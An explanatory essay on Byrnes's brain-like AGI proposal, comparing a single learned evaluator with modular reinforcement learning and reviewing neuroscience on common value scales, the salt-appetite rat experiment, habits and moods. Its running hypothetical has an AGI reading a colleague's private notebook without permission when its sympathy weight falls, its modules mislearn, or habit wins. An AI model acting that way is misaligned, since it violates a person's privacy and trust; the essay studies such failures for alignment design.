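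Most new situations combine familiar things, and Byrnes suggests that the evaluator's guess is roughly a weighted average of the parts' values. For the thought of a teddy bear on a bed, the parts might include that particular bear, teddy bears in general and fuzzy things. When a reader objected that he had given little reason to believe this, Byrnes agreed that he hadn't justified it. If he is right, the AGI's first reaction to another colleague's diary would depend on which parts it noticed, and it might notice only the new information.

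The AGI could do better by thinking ahead. Another reader of Byrnes's series observed that an AI playing a video game can avoid an enemy it has never lost to if it values winning and sees that the enemy would prevent a win. Similarly, an AGI that had learned from other incidents to value distress at −8 could foresee its colleague's reaction and reject the plan without ever opening the notebook, rather than having to upset the colleague four times first.

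But a correct prediction doesn't always change the evaluator's score. Byrnes has never taken cocaine. He is confident it would give him intense feelings, but he is mostly indifferent to the thought of taking it, because his evaluator learns strongly from direct experience and only weakly from what he hears or reads. This is why people get addicted to cocaine by using it, not by reading about it. An AGI that knew about jealousy only from books might correctly predict that a plan would make its colleague jealous and still give the plan a positive score.

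## What happens when each drive has its own learner

In Byrnes's design, curiosity and sympathy train the same evaluator. An engineer could instead give each drive its own complete learner and add a rule for combining their outputs. This approach is called modular reinforcement learning, and researchers have been building such systems for more than twenty years.

### Adding up separate estimates

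*Q-Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Russell and Zimdars, 2003) describes a very simple version, in which each module has its own reward function and learning process. Each module sends a central arbitrator a Q-value for every available action. This is the module's estimate of the future reward from its own drive if the system takes that action now. The arbitrator adds up the Q-values for each action and picks the action with the highest total.

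In the notebook case, the curiosity module would send values of 5 for reading and 3 for asking, and the sympathy module would send −8 for reading and 0 for asking. The totals are −3 for reading and 3 for asking, so the AGI asks, as it would with a single evaluator. Russell and Zimdars prefer this design to ones in which modules only recommend actions. If the curiosity module only recommended reading and the sympathy module only recommended asking, the arbitrator could not tell that the two actions differ by 8 for the sympathy module and by only 2 for the curiosity module.

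A Q-value also depends on what the system does after the action, and two standard learning rules handle this differently. Both are forms of temporal-difference learning:

Sarsa: Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Q-learning: Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γ maxₓ Q(s′, x) − Q(s, a)]

In Sarsa, a′ is the action that the whole system actually takes next. In Q-learning, each module instead uses the next action with the highest Q-value by its own estimates, whether or not the system will take it. Russell and Zimdars showed that the system as a whole learns the best policy for the summed rewards if every module uses Sarsa, but generally not if every module uses Q-learning.

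Suppose the AGI has to choose between going to its colleague's desk and going to an archive downstairs, with no discounting. The archive holds new information worth 4 to curiosity, and using it upsets nobody. With Q-learning, the curiosity module values the desk at 5, because its best action there is to read the notebook, and the sympathy module values the desk at 0, because its best action there is to ask. The desk totals 5 and the archive 4, so the AGI goes to the desk. There it asks for permission, as before, and gets only 3.

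With Sarsa, the curiosity module would learn that going to the desk leads to asking, so it would value the desk at 3. The total would also be 3, and the AGI would go to the archive.

Russell and Zimdars call the mistake in Q-learning the illusion of control. *Prioritized Soft Q-Decomposition for Lexicographic Reinforcement Learning* (2023) builds on their method but transforms the modules' tasks so that a sum can preserve an order of priority, much like the rule that puts avoiding distress ahead of curiosity.

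### A system that never moves

Laroche, Fatemi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-Advisor Reinforcement Learning*, showed that the illusion of control can stop a system from doing anything. Suppose there are two goals, each worth 1, one step to the left and one step to the right. Reaching either goal ends the episode, so the system can have only one of them. It can also wait where it is. If γ = 0.9 and each goal has a module that uses Q-learning, the estimates are:

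| Action | Left module | Right module | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go left | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Go right | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Wait | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.8 |

Each module values waiting at 0.9 because it computes that value as if the system will go to that module's goal on the next step. The system therefore waits. On the next step the estimates are the same, so it waits again and never reaches either goal.

Experience doesn't correct the error. Each time the system waits, a module updates its estimate of the value of waiting toward the reward of 0 plus 0.9 times the value of its own best next action. That action's value is still 1, so the target is 0.9 however long the system has waited.

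A single evaluator would value waiting at 0.9, because it can count only one goal, and would move at once. Modules that used Sarsa would also stop waiting. If the system kept waiting, both modules would learn that waiting brings no reward, and moving would become the better option. Once the system had settled on going left, the left module would value waiting at 0.9 and the right module would value it at 0. Their total of 0.9 is still less than the value of moving, which is 1.

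Laroche and colleagues call this situation an attractor. If the goals are worth r₁ and r₂, waiting has a total value of γ(r₁ + r₂), and the system gets stuck when that exceeds both r₁ and r₂. For two equal goals, this happens when γ is above 0.5. With γ = 0.9, one goal would have to be worth more than nine times as much as the other before the system would pursue it.

The paper compares this to Buridan's ass, the donkey in a philosophical puzzle that is equally hungry and thirsty and dies because it can't choose between food and water. A coin toss would break the donkey's tie, but it wouldn't help this system, because waiting scores higher than either goal.

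Attractors can also occur when the goals are compatible. In another of the paper's examples, an agent stands against a wall with three fruits nearby, placed so that a step towards one is a step away from the other two. The agent could collect all three, but if γ is above 0.5, walking into the wall has the highest total, so it stays where it is.

Laroche and colleagues tested this in Pac-Boy, a simplified version of Pac-Man. The player gains 1 point for each fruit and loses 10 for touching a ghost. The whole game has about 10²⁸ possible states, but each fruit's module had only 152, because it tracked only which of 76 positions the player was in and whether that fruit was still there. This reduction is a large part of the appeal of modules. *Modeling sensory-motor decisions in natural behavior* gives a similar reason for using modules to model people, since the burden on a single learner grows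 exponentially with the number of variables it tracks.

With a discount factor (γ) of 0.9, the Q-learning modules sent Pac-Boy to the middle of the maze, where he stood still until a ghost came close. With γ = 0.4, he played almost perfectly. But a low discount factor shrinks the value of distant rewards so much that a little random noise can hide them. Modules that estimated the value of the whole system's behavior played almost perfectly with γ = 0.9 and were much less affected by noise.

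The proof that such modules find the best policy requires each module to have access to the full state, because otherwise it can't predict what the system will do. Pac-Boy's modules did well without this guarantee. The AGI's sympathy module therefore couldn't ignore everything except people's feelings if it were to have the guarantee. To predict whether the AGI will read a notebook, the module needs some information about how interesting the notebook is.

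### Combining drives without a common scale

Adding Q-values makes sense only if the values for curiosity and sympathy are in the same unit. In *On the Difficulty of Modular Reinforcement Learning for Real-World Partial Programming*, Bhat, Isbell and Mateas (2006) argue that designers shouldn't assume this, because in real problems the modules may have different and conflicting goals. They use a result from voting theory to argue that no fair arbitrator exists for such modules.

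That result is the economist Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem. It applies to voters who rank at least three options without saying how much they prefer one to another. Arrow proved that no rule can turn every possible set of rankings into a consistent group ranking and also satisfy three conditions. The group must prefer one option to another whenever every voter does. Its ranking of any two options must depend only on how the voters rank those two. No single voter's preferences may always prevail.

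Majority voting shows the problem. Suppose the AGI has a third drive, to save effort, and a third plan, to leave the notebook alone. Asking takes the most effort, because the AGI has to go and find its colleague. The colleague also likes being asked, so sympathy slightly favours asking over leaving the notebook alone. The rankings are:

| Drive | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curiosity | Read | Ask | Leave it |
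| Sympathy | Ask | Leave it | Read |
| Saving effort | Leave it | Read | Ask |

Two of the three drives prefer reading to asking, two prefer asking to leaving the notebook alone, and two prefer leaving it alone to reading. Each drive ranks the plans consistently, but the majority's preferences form a cycle. If the arbitrator compared two plans and then compared the winner with the third, the result would depend on which two it compared first.

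Scores would break the cycle. Suppose sympathy gives +1 for asking, saving effort gives −1 for reading and −2 for asking, and every drive gives 0 for leaving the notebook alone. The totals are −4 for reading, +2 for asking and 0 for leaving it alone, so the AGI asks.

But the scores help only if they share a unit. Dividing all of sympathy's scores by ten would leave its ranking of the plans unchanged but put reading ahead, just as cutting sympathy's weight does. Unless something fixes the size of a sympathy point, neither result is more correct. *Composable Modular Reinforcement Learning* reports that systems that add up modules' preferences perform worse when the modules' reward scales are incomparable, so programmers can't simply combine modules written separately.

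Arrow's theorem doesn't apply when rewards from all the drives are measured on a common scale. In Byrnes's design, the steering subsystem supplies that scale. Programmers could supply the same scale to a set of modules, so the theorem is no reason to prefer one learner to several. The theorem is a problem for designs in which drives vote or in which nobody has settled how much a point from each drive is worth. A common scale doesn't make the result fair to every drive, because whoever sets the scale decides how much each drive counts.

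Bhat and colleagues propose treating arbitration as scheduling, which avoids comparing the modules' preferences and makes the trade-offs explicit. For example, a designer might allot each drive a share of the day. This could work for eating and exploring, which can take turns, but it would work badly for sympathy, because an AGI whose sympathy module was in charge for a quarter of the day could read the notebook during the other three quarters.

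### One learner against four

The main evidence that separate learners can do better comes from the experiments with simulated bodies in *Having multiple selves helps learning agents explore and adapt* (Zack Dulberg, Rachit Dubey, Isabel Berwian and Jonathan Cohen, 2023). *Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives* (Dulberg, Dubey and colleagues, 2022) describes an earlier version of this work.

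The 2022 agents lived on a grid with a different resource concentrated in each corner. Each agent had to keep four internal levels, one for each resource, close to 5. The levels started at 0.5 and fell by 0.004 per step. The resources never ran out, but an agent that stayed in one corner would fill one level while the other three kept falling. Each agent could see only its own levels and the nine squares around it, and it had to learn in a single run of 30,000 steps.

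One design used a single neural network that learned from a combined reward. The other, the modular agent, used four networks, one for each need, and added up their Q-values. Each of the four received the same inputs as the single network. Both designs had about 1.09 million parameters in total, so the modular agent's advantage didn't come from size.

Agents like these usually make random moves at first to discover what is around them, then gradually make fewer of them. The researchers varied the length of this phase from 1 step to 10,000. The single learner did better with a longer phase, but the modular agent hardly needed one. With just one step, it did at least as well as the best single learners.

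In a second test, the researchers fixed one internal level halfway through the run at 20, a value neither agent had encountered. The modular agent kept the other three levels steady, but the single learner's were badly disturbed and didn't clearly recover. In the 2023 paper, modular agents also coped well with changing environments and with more needs.

Dulberg and colleagues suggest that modular agents explore without being specifically instructed to. When the water module has the most influence, the agent goes to the water, and the food module learns about a part of the grid it wouldn't have chosen to visit. They also think each network's task is easier because the network can specialize in what matters for one need.

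Laroche and colleagues also found that a design that is worse in theory can perform better when experience is limited. They trained neural networks on 1,000 examples of correct values for a small grid with five fruits. When an agent knows the values exactly, those that Q-learning modules would compute lead to worse behaviour than the true optimal ones. But the networks learned the Q-learning values more easily and behaved better with them.

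The 2022 experiment is hard to apply to an AGI partly because of its discount factor. The researchers chose γ = 0.5 because it was best for the single learner, and used it for both designs. At that value, a reward ten steps away counts for less than a thousandth of an immediate one, so an AGI that planned months ahead would need a much higher γ. The modules used Q-learning, which can produce attractors when γ is high. In the example with two goals, waiting and moving tie at exactly 0.5.

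The designs also had different rewards. The single learner's reward was the fall in √(Σd⁴), where d is the distance of each level from its target. For a module with only one need, this reduces to the fall in d². If food is 3 below its target and water is 4 below, the single learner gets about 5.6 for a unit of water and 1.9 for a unit of food, while the modules get 7 and 5. The single learner thus had a much stronger incentive to deal with its worst shortage first, and some of the difference in performance may come from this rather than from the number of learners.

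The single learner's formula comes from homeostatic reinforcement learning, in which reward is the reduction of a drive and the drive measures how far the body is from its ideal state. In *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning*, a review of this research, Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin (2025) point out that under some versions of the formula, a strong need lowers the reward for satisfying an unrelated one. In the example, the reward for the unit of food is 1.9, but would be 5 if the agent weren't short of water. Yoshida and colleagues say that this kind of competition between needs occurs in behaviour. Rewards that each depend on a single need don't reflect it, although an arbitrator could still produce some competition when it chose an action.

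In their review, they rate the 2023 paper as "of outstanding interest" but cite no replication. Gutkin helped create the framework that the paper extends, so the rating doesn't come from an outsider. Most of the work they describe, including systems that learn to control simulated bodies and real robots, uses a single drive function for all the needs.

Dulberg and colleagues mention that a better arbitrator might learn to adjust the weight of each drive as circumstances change. It would need a reward that reflected how well the whole system was doing, so the design would again have a single evaluator, one level above the drives.

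### Whether a module is an agent

A module is more like an agent than one of Byrnes's innate drives is. It learns, estimates the later effects of an action, and keeps those estimates when the arbitrator chooses something else. But the modules in these experiments only score a fixed list of actions, such as the four directions Pac-Boy can move, and don't come up with plans.

One test is whether a module could run the system by itself. Suppose someone removed the sympathy module just before the AGI chose between the desk and the archive. A curiosity module trained with Q-learning would value the desk at 5 and the archive at 4, so it would send the AGI to the desk to read the notebook, which is the best plan for curiosity. A module trained with Sarsa would value the desk at only 3, because the complete system used to ask for permission there. It would send the AGI to the archive until it learned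 that nothing now prevented the AGI from reading the notebook.

So the modules that could take control immediately are the ones that make the whole system choose badly. Modules that contribute accurate estimates to a joint decision have learned how the whole system behaves and are less ready to act alone. The separate estimates for each drive in Byrnes's proposal are of this second kind.

Modules of either kind also can't bargain. A person who knew that an arbitrator was adding up scores might exaggerate by claiming that reading the notebook was worth 50. A module can't keep exaggerating, because each time the system reads the notebook, the learning rule moves the estimate back towards the actual reward. Other designs are closer to a real society. AIhub's *Decentralized reinforcement learning* (2020) describes one in which simple agents reach decisions through local economic transactions.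 It compares ordinary reinforcement learning, which has one objective, to a command economy.

Philosophers have applied stricter standards to the self. *Saving the Baby*, by Ismael, discusses Daniel Dennett's view that human behaviour comes from many autonomous subsystems with no central supervision, like a termite colony that only looks purposeful from outside. Ismael contrasts this with a system that steers by an internal model of itself and its environment. Neither the single learner nor the four separate learners on the grid have such a model. A brain-like AGI would have one, and the whole system would share it unless designers built a separate model for each drive.

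A module would be much more like an agent if it also had its own Thought Generator. If curiosity's generator learned only from curiosity's rewards, it would keep proposing ways to read the notebook, even if those plans scored badly after the arbitrator added sympathy's estimate. A shared Thought Generator that learned from the total would propose such plans less and less often.

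## What brains show about a single evaluator

Byrnes modelled his design on the brain, so evidence from brains is relevant to whether a single evaluator is realistic. But "single evaluator" is ambiguous. A brain might store one value for each situation, as the AGI comes to store −3 for reading the notebook. Or it might store several predictions, such as how much food and how much water to expect, and combine them into one score when it chooses. Brains also seem to have several control systems, which might not share a score.

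### One scale for different goods

Economists often assume that people choose between unlike things, such as a sandwich and a magazine, as if they valued both on one scale. In *The root of all value*, Levy and Glimcher (2012) looked for such a scale in the brain. Their meta-analysis of earlier results pointed to part of the ventromedial prefrontal cortex (vmPFC), an area low in the middle of the frontal lobes.

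Most of this evidence comes from brain scans that use blood oxygen as an indirect measure of neural activity. Researchers work out how much a person values various things, then look for areas whose activity rises with that value. *Mapping the Neural Basis of Neuroeconomics with Functional Magnetic Resonance Imaging* describes an experiment by Chib and colleagues, who found a region of the vmPFC that tracked how much people would pay for money, trinkets and snacks. Another review, *The role of reinforcement learning and value-based decision-making frameworks*, cites a meta-analysis in which several areas responded to the value of rewards, but only the vmPFC did so for each type of reward separately.

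A brain area could respond to both food and money without putting them on the same scale. On a common scale, the activity that represents five points of curiosity would also have to represent five points of anything else. The best evidence for a common scale comes from experiments on trade-offs. *Incomparability and Incommensurability in Choice* reports one in which activity in the back part of the vmPFC tracked the rate at which people exchanged money for the sight of attractive faces. The paper still questions whether the brain has such a scale.

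One problem is that valuable things also attract attention. *Distributed neural representation of saliency controlled value and category* points out that the strongest earlier studies used only rewards, so the activity they measured might reflect how important an item was rather than how good. Punishments separate the two, since a painful shock is important but bad. Scans also average over many neurons, so two rewards could activate the same area through different cells.

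Shuster and Levy (2018), in *Common Sense in Choice*, used a stricter test than overlap. People chose between a safe option and a lottery, which they either saw or heard. A program trained to predict a lottery's value from brain activity in one condition could also predict it in the other. The front part of the vmPFC tracked value in both conditions. But the visual cortex also responded to the value of lotteries people saw, and the auditory cortex to the value of those they heard, so value affects brain activity outside the vmPFC too.

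One theoretical argument for a common scale is that the brain would have less to store. It could compare 20 goods using 20 values, but would need 190 exchange rates if it stored one for every pair. In *The case for value as a common currency in decision-making*, Sripada (2026) calls this kind of reasoning the "How else?" argument. It resembles Byrnes's argument about the couch and the gym. Sripada adds that a common currency is an empirical claim, which could hold for only some kinds of decision.

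Sripada's definition allows a brain to value each feature of an option separately before combining the results. A common scale in the vmPFC would therefore fit a brain that adds up separate predictions just as well as one that stores only totals. It also wouldn't show that the vmPFC is Byrnes's evaluator, because Byrnes expects the Thought Assessors to be mainly in the striatum and related structures deep in the brain, according to the essay in Asterisk.

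### Reward as a fall in need

A second line of work starts with the body. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, proposed that an animal's reward is the fall in a single measure of all its needs. Each bodily variable, such as temperature or blood sugar, has a current level hᵢ and an ideal level hᵢ*. The overall drive is

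D(H) = (Σᵢ |hᵢ* − hᵢ|ⁿ)^(1/m)

where H stands for all the current levels together, and n and m determine how strongly large shortages count. If an outcome changes the levels by K, its reward is

r = D(H) − D(H + K)

When n and m are both 2, D is the straight-line distance from the ideal state. Suppose an animal is again 3 units short of food and 4 units short of water. Its drive is √(9 + 16) = 5. A meal that supplies the missing food lowers the drive to 4, so the reward is 1. If the animal weren't thirsty, the same meal would give a reward of 3.

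Keramati and Gutkin cite evidence that animals' needs compete in this way. Hunger suppresses sexual behaviour, for instance, and a lack of calcium reduces the appetite for phosphorus. They also want their model to make food more rewarding to a hungrier animal, which requires n to be larger than m. The single learner's formula in the grid experiment meets this condition, with n = 4 and m = 2.

They proved that an animal that maximizes this reward also keeps its needs as low as possible over time, provided that it discounts the future. Written in separate time steps, the proof takes one line:

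Σₜ γᵗ(Dₜ − Dₜ₊₁) = D₀ − (1 − γ) Σₜ γᵗDₜ₊₁

The left side is the total discounted reward. The animal can't change D₀, its drive at the start, so it can increase the total only by reducing the discounted sum of its later drives. Without discounting, the drives in between would cancel, and only those at the start and end would matter. An animal could then let itself get dangerously thirsty without reducing its total reward, as long as it drank later.

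If this theory is right, hunger and thirst combine in the reward before any evaluator learns from it. But the proof is about what such a reward would achieve and doesn't show that brains compute it. Keramati and Gutkin found some support in an older experiment on thirsty animals. The animals learned to peck a key that delivered water to the mouth, but not one that delivered the same amount straight to the stomach. They stopped responding once they had enough water by either route. This suggests that reward depends on an estimate of what water will do for the body, based on its taste and feel, rather than on its actual effect. A fixed rule in the steering subsystem could supply that estimate.

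The formula also needs an ideal level for every drive. That makes sense for salt or temperature, but it's unclear what the ideal level of curiosity or sympathy would be.

### The salt experiment

The clearest evidence against a single stored value comes from a rat experiment that Byrnes uses to explain how the steering subsystem overrides a guess. In *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, Robinson and Berridge (2013) trained 12 female rats with three levers. Whenever the first lever slid into the cage with its own sound, a tube put salt water into the rat's mouth. The water was 9 percent salt, about three times as salty as seawater, and the rats reacted to it with disgust. The second lever came with a different sound and predicted sugar water, and the third predicted nothing.

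The rats didn't have to press anything to get either liquid, but they still learned to approach and nibble the sugar lever and to turn away from the salt lever. Some pressed themselves against the opposite wall when the salt lever appeared.

After at least 50 pairings, Robinson and Berridge injected the rats with two drugs that mimic the effects of a severe lack of sodium. The rats had never been in that state. The next day, the researchers presented the levers without any liquid, so the rats couldn't discover that salt now tasted good.

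When the salt lever first appeared, the rats went straight to it and within a few seconds were grasping, sniffing and nibbling it. They pressed it over 1,000 percent more than on any earlier day. They approached the sugar lever about as much as before and still ignored the third lever, so the drugs hadn't simply made them more active. More than 80 percent also made the facial movements that rats make in response to pleasant tastes, before they had tasted anything.

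Later that day the rats received the salt water again and mostly reacted with pleasure, but this didn't make the lever any more attractive. After several days with free access to salt, their sodium returned to normal and the lever became partly repulsive again, even though they hadn't tasted the 9 percent solution since the day of the test.

Suppose the salt lever had a stored value of −4 at the end of training. Under temporal-difference learning, that value changes only when the rat experiences a prediction error. The rats had no new experience with the lever before it first appeared in the test, so its value should still have been −4, and they should have backed away. A faster learning rate wouldn't change this prediction. Storing a separate value for each bodily state wouldn't change it either, because the rats had never learned a value for a lack of sodium.

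The result therefore rules out a single stored number as a complete account of how the rats valued the lever. But it's compatible with a single score that the brain calculates on the spot. Robinson and Berridge suggest that the lever brought back a memory of saltiness, and that the rats' current state gave this memory a new value. In their equation, the lever's present value is

r + log κ + γV′

Here r is what the rat learned about the lever, κ reflects the rat's current state, and V′ is the learned value of what comes next. In the state the rat trained in, κ is 1, so log κ is zero and the learned value stays the same. If r is −4 and V′ is zero, the lever becomes attractive when κ exceeds about 55. The change in κ has to be specific to salt, since the third lever didn't become attractive.

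Homeostatic reinforcement learning gives the same reversal if the rat can predict how much salt is coming. Suppose the rat's ideal sodium level is 10 and the lever leads it to expect 4 more units. At a level of 10, the salt would raise the drive from 0 to 4, a reward of −4. At a level of 4, the same expected 4 units would lower the drive from 6 to 2, a reward of +4.

Recordings from dopamine neurons are consistent with this. These neurons are thought to carry the prediction errors that the brain learns from. In *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium*, the taste of salt lowered their activity in rats below its normal level. After sodium depletion, the same taste produced larger peaks in activity than sugar did.

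The experiment is limited because it used few rats and tested the need for salt, for which evolution may have provided special circuits. Robinson and Berridge also acknowledge that training with the sugar lever may have made it easier for the rats to find a metal lever attractive. That would help explain why they nibbled the salt lever, but not why they stopped avoiding it only when they lacked salt.

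### Separate values for food and water

Beren Millidge has proposed a way for the brain to revalue things without planning ahead. In the model that Millidge, Song and colleagues (2024) present in *Reward Bases*, the brain learns a separate value for each type of reward and adds them up according to its present needs:

V = Σ mᵢVᵢ

This is the sum that Byrnes suggested for real-time steering, but here the weights mᵢ come from the body. If the lever has a salt value of 4, a weight of −1 makes its total −4 and a weight of +1 makes it +4. The rat doesn't have to learn anything new about the lever when the weight changes. Millidge and colleagues tested the idea on a simulated agent in a grid with three kinds of reward. Once the agent had learned a value for each kind, it could immediately calculate the right totals for new weights.

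Like the Sarsa modules' estimates, these separate values describe the behaviour of the whole animal. The model can also approximate the homeostatic formula. In the example with shortages of 3 for food and 4 for water, a very small amount of food reduces the drive by about 3/5 of that amount, and a very small amount of water reduces it by about 4/5. A brain could use these fractions as weights on separate predictions of food and water. The approximation fails for large amounts, because too much food would take the animal past its ideal level.

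Millidge and colleagues prefer this explanation to planning partly because fruit flies, which have no cortex, also adjust their behaviour to their needs. Their model predicts that some dopamine neurons will respond more to errors about food and others more to errors about drink. To check this, they reanalysed recordings from a monkey that saw pictures predicting different amounts of banana or juice. Some neurons responded most to the banana pictures, others responded most to the juice pictures, and some tracked overall value.

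The data came from 19 neurons in one monkey, and Millidge and colleagues call the test preliminary. The evidence for specialized dopamine neurons is stronger in insects. In flies, different dopamine neurons respond to sugar, water, courtship and unpleasant events, and they send their signals to different compartments of the fly's main learning centre. The essay in Asterisk puts the number of kinds of these neurons at about 20.

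Dopamine neurons can also differ for reasons unrelated to drives. Lee and colleagues proposed in *Nature Neuroscience* in 2024 that each neuron calculates its prediction error from only some features of the situation. One neuron might use what the animal sees and another how fast it is moving. *Pre-existing visual responses in a projection-defined dopamine population explain individual learning trajectories* reports visual responses in a group of dopamine neurons that fit this model, though the signals might instead come from a visual area in the brainstem. A single evaluator could use many such features, and the neurons' errors would still all concern one kind of value.

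Some dopamine signals may not be about value. In the preprint *Dopaminergic responses to identity prediction errors*, Takahashi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) recorded from rats while changing either the number of drops of a reward or its flavour. The neurons fired more when the rat received extra drops, and also when only the flavour changed. An evaluator that tracked only total value would not signal an error when the flavour changed to an equally good one. But a brain could use information about flavour to work out what a reward is worth when its needs change.

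The review *Recent advances in understanding the role of phasic dopamine activity*, however, describes the reward prediction error as a fairly uniform response that varies between neurons in only one parameter. It attributes much of the variety in dopamine activity to movement and other aspects of behaviour.

Byrnes's model can accommodate most of this variety. Its many Thought Assessors predict different things, so they need different error signals. A neuron that helps the brain predict goosebumps needn't respond like one that helps it predict valence. Varied dopamine signals are evidence against the brain having a single learning signal, but they don't show that valence has parts. The neurons for banana and juice are more relevant to that question, since food and drink both contribute to valence.

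*Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain* (Chen and Macosko, 2026), which hasn't yet been peer reviewed, offers evidence for a division between innate drives and learning. Maps of the mouse brain show that the hypothalamus and brainstem contain many specialized cell types, while the cortex and striatum contain many copies of fewer types. Chen and Macosko argue that the hypothalamus and brainstem hold innate drives, and that the cortex and striatum learn. They also describe the steering subsystem as an arbiter that translates competing pressures into a common currency of pleasure, pain and drive. The cell counts support the idea of many innate circuits, but they can't show that an arbiter combines the circuits' outputs.

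### Habits, reactions and plans

All of this assumes that the score controls behaviour. Many neuroscientists think several systems share that control. Pavlovian control produces innate reactions to cues, such as approaching a signal for food even when this achieves nothing. Habitual control repeats actions that past rewards have strengthened. Deliberate control predicts the result of an action and evaluates whether that result is worth having.

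To distinguish habits from deliberate actions, researchers teach a rat to press a lever for food and then make the food unappealing, for example by letting the rat eat its fill. A rat that is predicting the result immediately presses less, while one acting out of habit carries on. Millidge and colleagues note that damage to one part of the striatum abolishes this adjustment, which suggests that the two kinds of control depend on partly different circuits.

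Their outputs may not even be comparable. A habit may be only a tendency to act, with no estimate of how good the action is. Suppose the AGI once worked in an archive where it was supposed to open every notebook on the desk. In the office, its habit inclines it to open the colleague's notebook, while deliberate control scores reading at −3 and asking at +3. The AGI can't directly compare that inclination with these scores.

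Sripada suggests that brains solve this problem by scoring the systems instead of the options. Suppose following habits has usually brought the AGI 2 points, and deliberating has brought 5, minus 1 for time and effort. Deliberating scores higher, 4 to 2, so the AGI deliberates and asks for permission. If it's in a hurry and the deduction rises to 4, habit scores higher, 2 to 1, and the AGI opens the notebook. Both systems have a value on one scale, but the low score for reading never affects the choice.

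Sripada cites experiments by Kool, Gershman and Cushman that support this account. People relied more on deliberate control when accuracy earned larger rewards, but not in tasks where deliberating didn't improve accuracy. If they simply thought harder whenever the stakes were high, they would have done so in both kinds of task.

He also argues that habits involve a common currency even if they contain no values, because the rewards that strengthen them have to be on one scale. Someone who learns to play rock, paper and scissors equally often may store only those three tendencies, but wins and losses shaped them. But a habit learned through a common currency could still outlast the need that created it.

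Byrnes disputes the usual division of the brain into model-free and model-based parts. He regards the whole brain as one system that learns with a model of the world, whereas Millidge treats the basal ganglia (which include the striatum) as model-free and the cortex as the planner. They disagree partly over what "model-based" means. Millidge reserves the term for systems that plan by explicitly simulating what will happen, step by step. Byrnes agrees that this kind of simulation isn't built into the brain, but he thinks people can learn to do it.

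On his account, a habit and a plan are both thoughts that receive a valence. In a habit, the thought of the action has a high valence by itself. In deliberation, the person also thinks about the result, and those thoughts receive a valence too. Innate reactions like flinching or crying come from the steering subsystem and don't need a plan with positive valence. This account would explain why people can act against their better judgement, without requiring a separate evaluator for habits. However, the single evaluator can still produce different results depending on whether the person thinks ahead.

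The salt experiment doesn't fit neatly into either category. The rats were reacting to a cue, as in Pavlovian control, but they seem to have used a memory of the salt's taste to make the kind of prediction usually associated with deliberate control. Robinson and Berridge also point to earlier experiments in which rats that newly needed salt didn't perform actions that would have got it until they had tasted it in their new state. In other experiments, though, rats short of sodium pressed more on a lever that they associated with salt.

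Byrnes's explanation doesn't easily account for the failures. If the thought of an action brings up a prediction of salt, the innate rule that makes salt attractive should apply to that thought too. He could reply that seeing a cue brings the taste to mind more strongly than thinking about an action does. The rats may instead have had one system that valued the cue and another that valued the action, and only the first responded to their new need.

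### The single evaluator that remains

Among versions of a single evaluator, a stage that combines separate predictions fits this evidence best. It explains how rats could revalue salt before tasting it again, and it fits the signs of a common scale in people choosing between goods. Byrnes's design has such a stage in the steering subsystem. The brain may still rely on stored values where no innate rule applies, as with the football fan who doesn't know why he watches.

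The evidence is weaker on whether every decision passes through the same stage. Most of the scans are of people making deliberate choices in a laboratory, and most of the results about changing needs come from animals. The two articles from 2026 are arguments about earlier findings, so they don't supply the missing evidence.

A more direct test would measure both kinds of valuation in the same animal. Researchers could teach rats that a lever signals salt and that pulling a chain produces it, then deprive them of sodium for the first time and present the lever and chain without delivering any salt. If the rats approached the lever but didn't pull the chain, even though they remembered what it did, a single combining stage would be hard to defend. If they did both, the earlier failures would look more like problems of memory or attention.

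## Why one evaluator can still act like several agents

Even if a stage that combines all the drives is part of every decision, the AGI's choices may not fit one consistent ranking. A plan's score depends on the current weights, how the AGI thinks about the plan, and how far away the consequences are. An observer who saw the AGI leave the notebook alone in the morning and read it in the afternoon might conclude that two agents were taking turns.

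### Moods

Suppose the colleague blames the AGI for a mistake, and anger cuts the AGI's weight on sympathy to 0.2, as the programmers did earlier. Reading the notebook then scores 3.4, higher than asking, at 3. An hour later the anger has passed, and reading scores −3 again.

The AGI scores reading only 0.4 points above asking when it is angry, but 6 points below asking when it is calm. While calm, it would therefore give up almost 6 points to make sure it asks instead of reading in anger, perhaps by getting the colleague to lock the notebook away. The same system scored the plans both times, even though this looks like one agent restraining another.

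Byrnes agrees with a reader who suggested that much of the variation in human personality comes from different weights on the innate drives, though he thinks the relationship is complicated. If so, an AGI whose weights on those drives changed with its mood would vary in personality over the day much as people vary from one another.

A mood could make a weight negative. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026), Byrnes proposes that human sympathy reverses for enemies, so that their suffering becomes rewarding. With a weight of −0.2, the colleague's distress would add 1.6 points, and reading would score 6.6. Byrnes thinks designers should leave this reversal out of an AGI, although he worries that an AGI without spite might be worse at simulating people's feelings.

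An agent can change how much weight it gives something without being inconsistent. A person who wants food before lunch but not afterwards is responding to a real change in what the food will do for them, as were the rats that wanted salt only when they lacked it. The colleague, however, suffers just as much whether or not the AGI is angry. Calling the AGI consistent by treating "reading while angry" and "reading while calm" as separate options would leave the claim of unity with very little content, because the same move could make almost any behaviour look consistent.

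### Three sets of plates

Preferences can also go in a circle while the weights stay fixed, because valence belongs to thoughts rather than outcomes. Byrnes imagines someone who has won a prize and can choose between sets of plates:

- A: five lovely plates
- B: five lovely plates and ten ugly ones
- C: five plates of ordinary quality

Given a choice between A and B, the winner takes B because it has more plates. They take C over B, and A over C, because the average quality is higher. They might pay a little to swap A for B, then B for C, then C for A, and end up with the plates they started with.

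Byrnes knows of no one who has run this exact experiment, which he bases on a similar case in Daniel Kahneman's *Thinking, Fast and Slow*. A reader objected that nobody should choose C over B, since B contains five better plates. Byrnes replied that if the plates were mixed together, many people would see a mostly chipped set and wouldn't think of throwing out the bad ones. He accepts that some people wouldn't have the circular preference.

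A majority vote among drives can also produce a cycle, but the prizewinner's preferences can cycle without separate voters. Their evaluator gives set B different scores depending on whether they think of it as a larger set or a shabby one.

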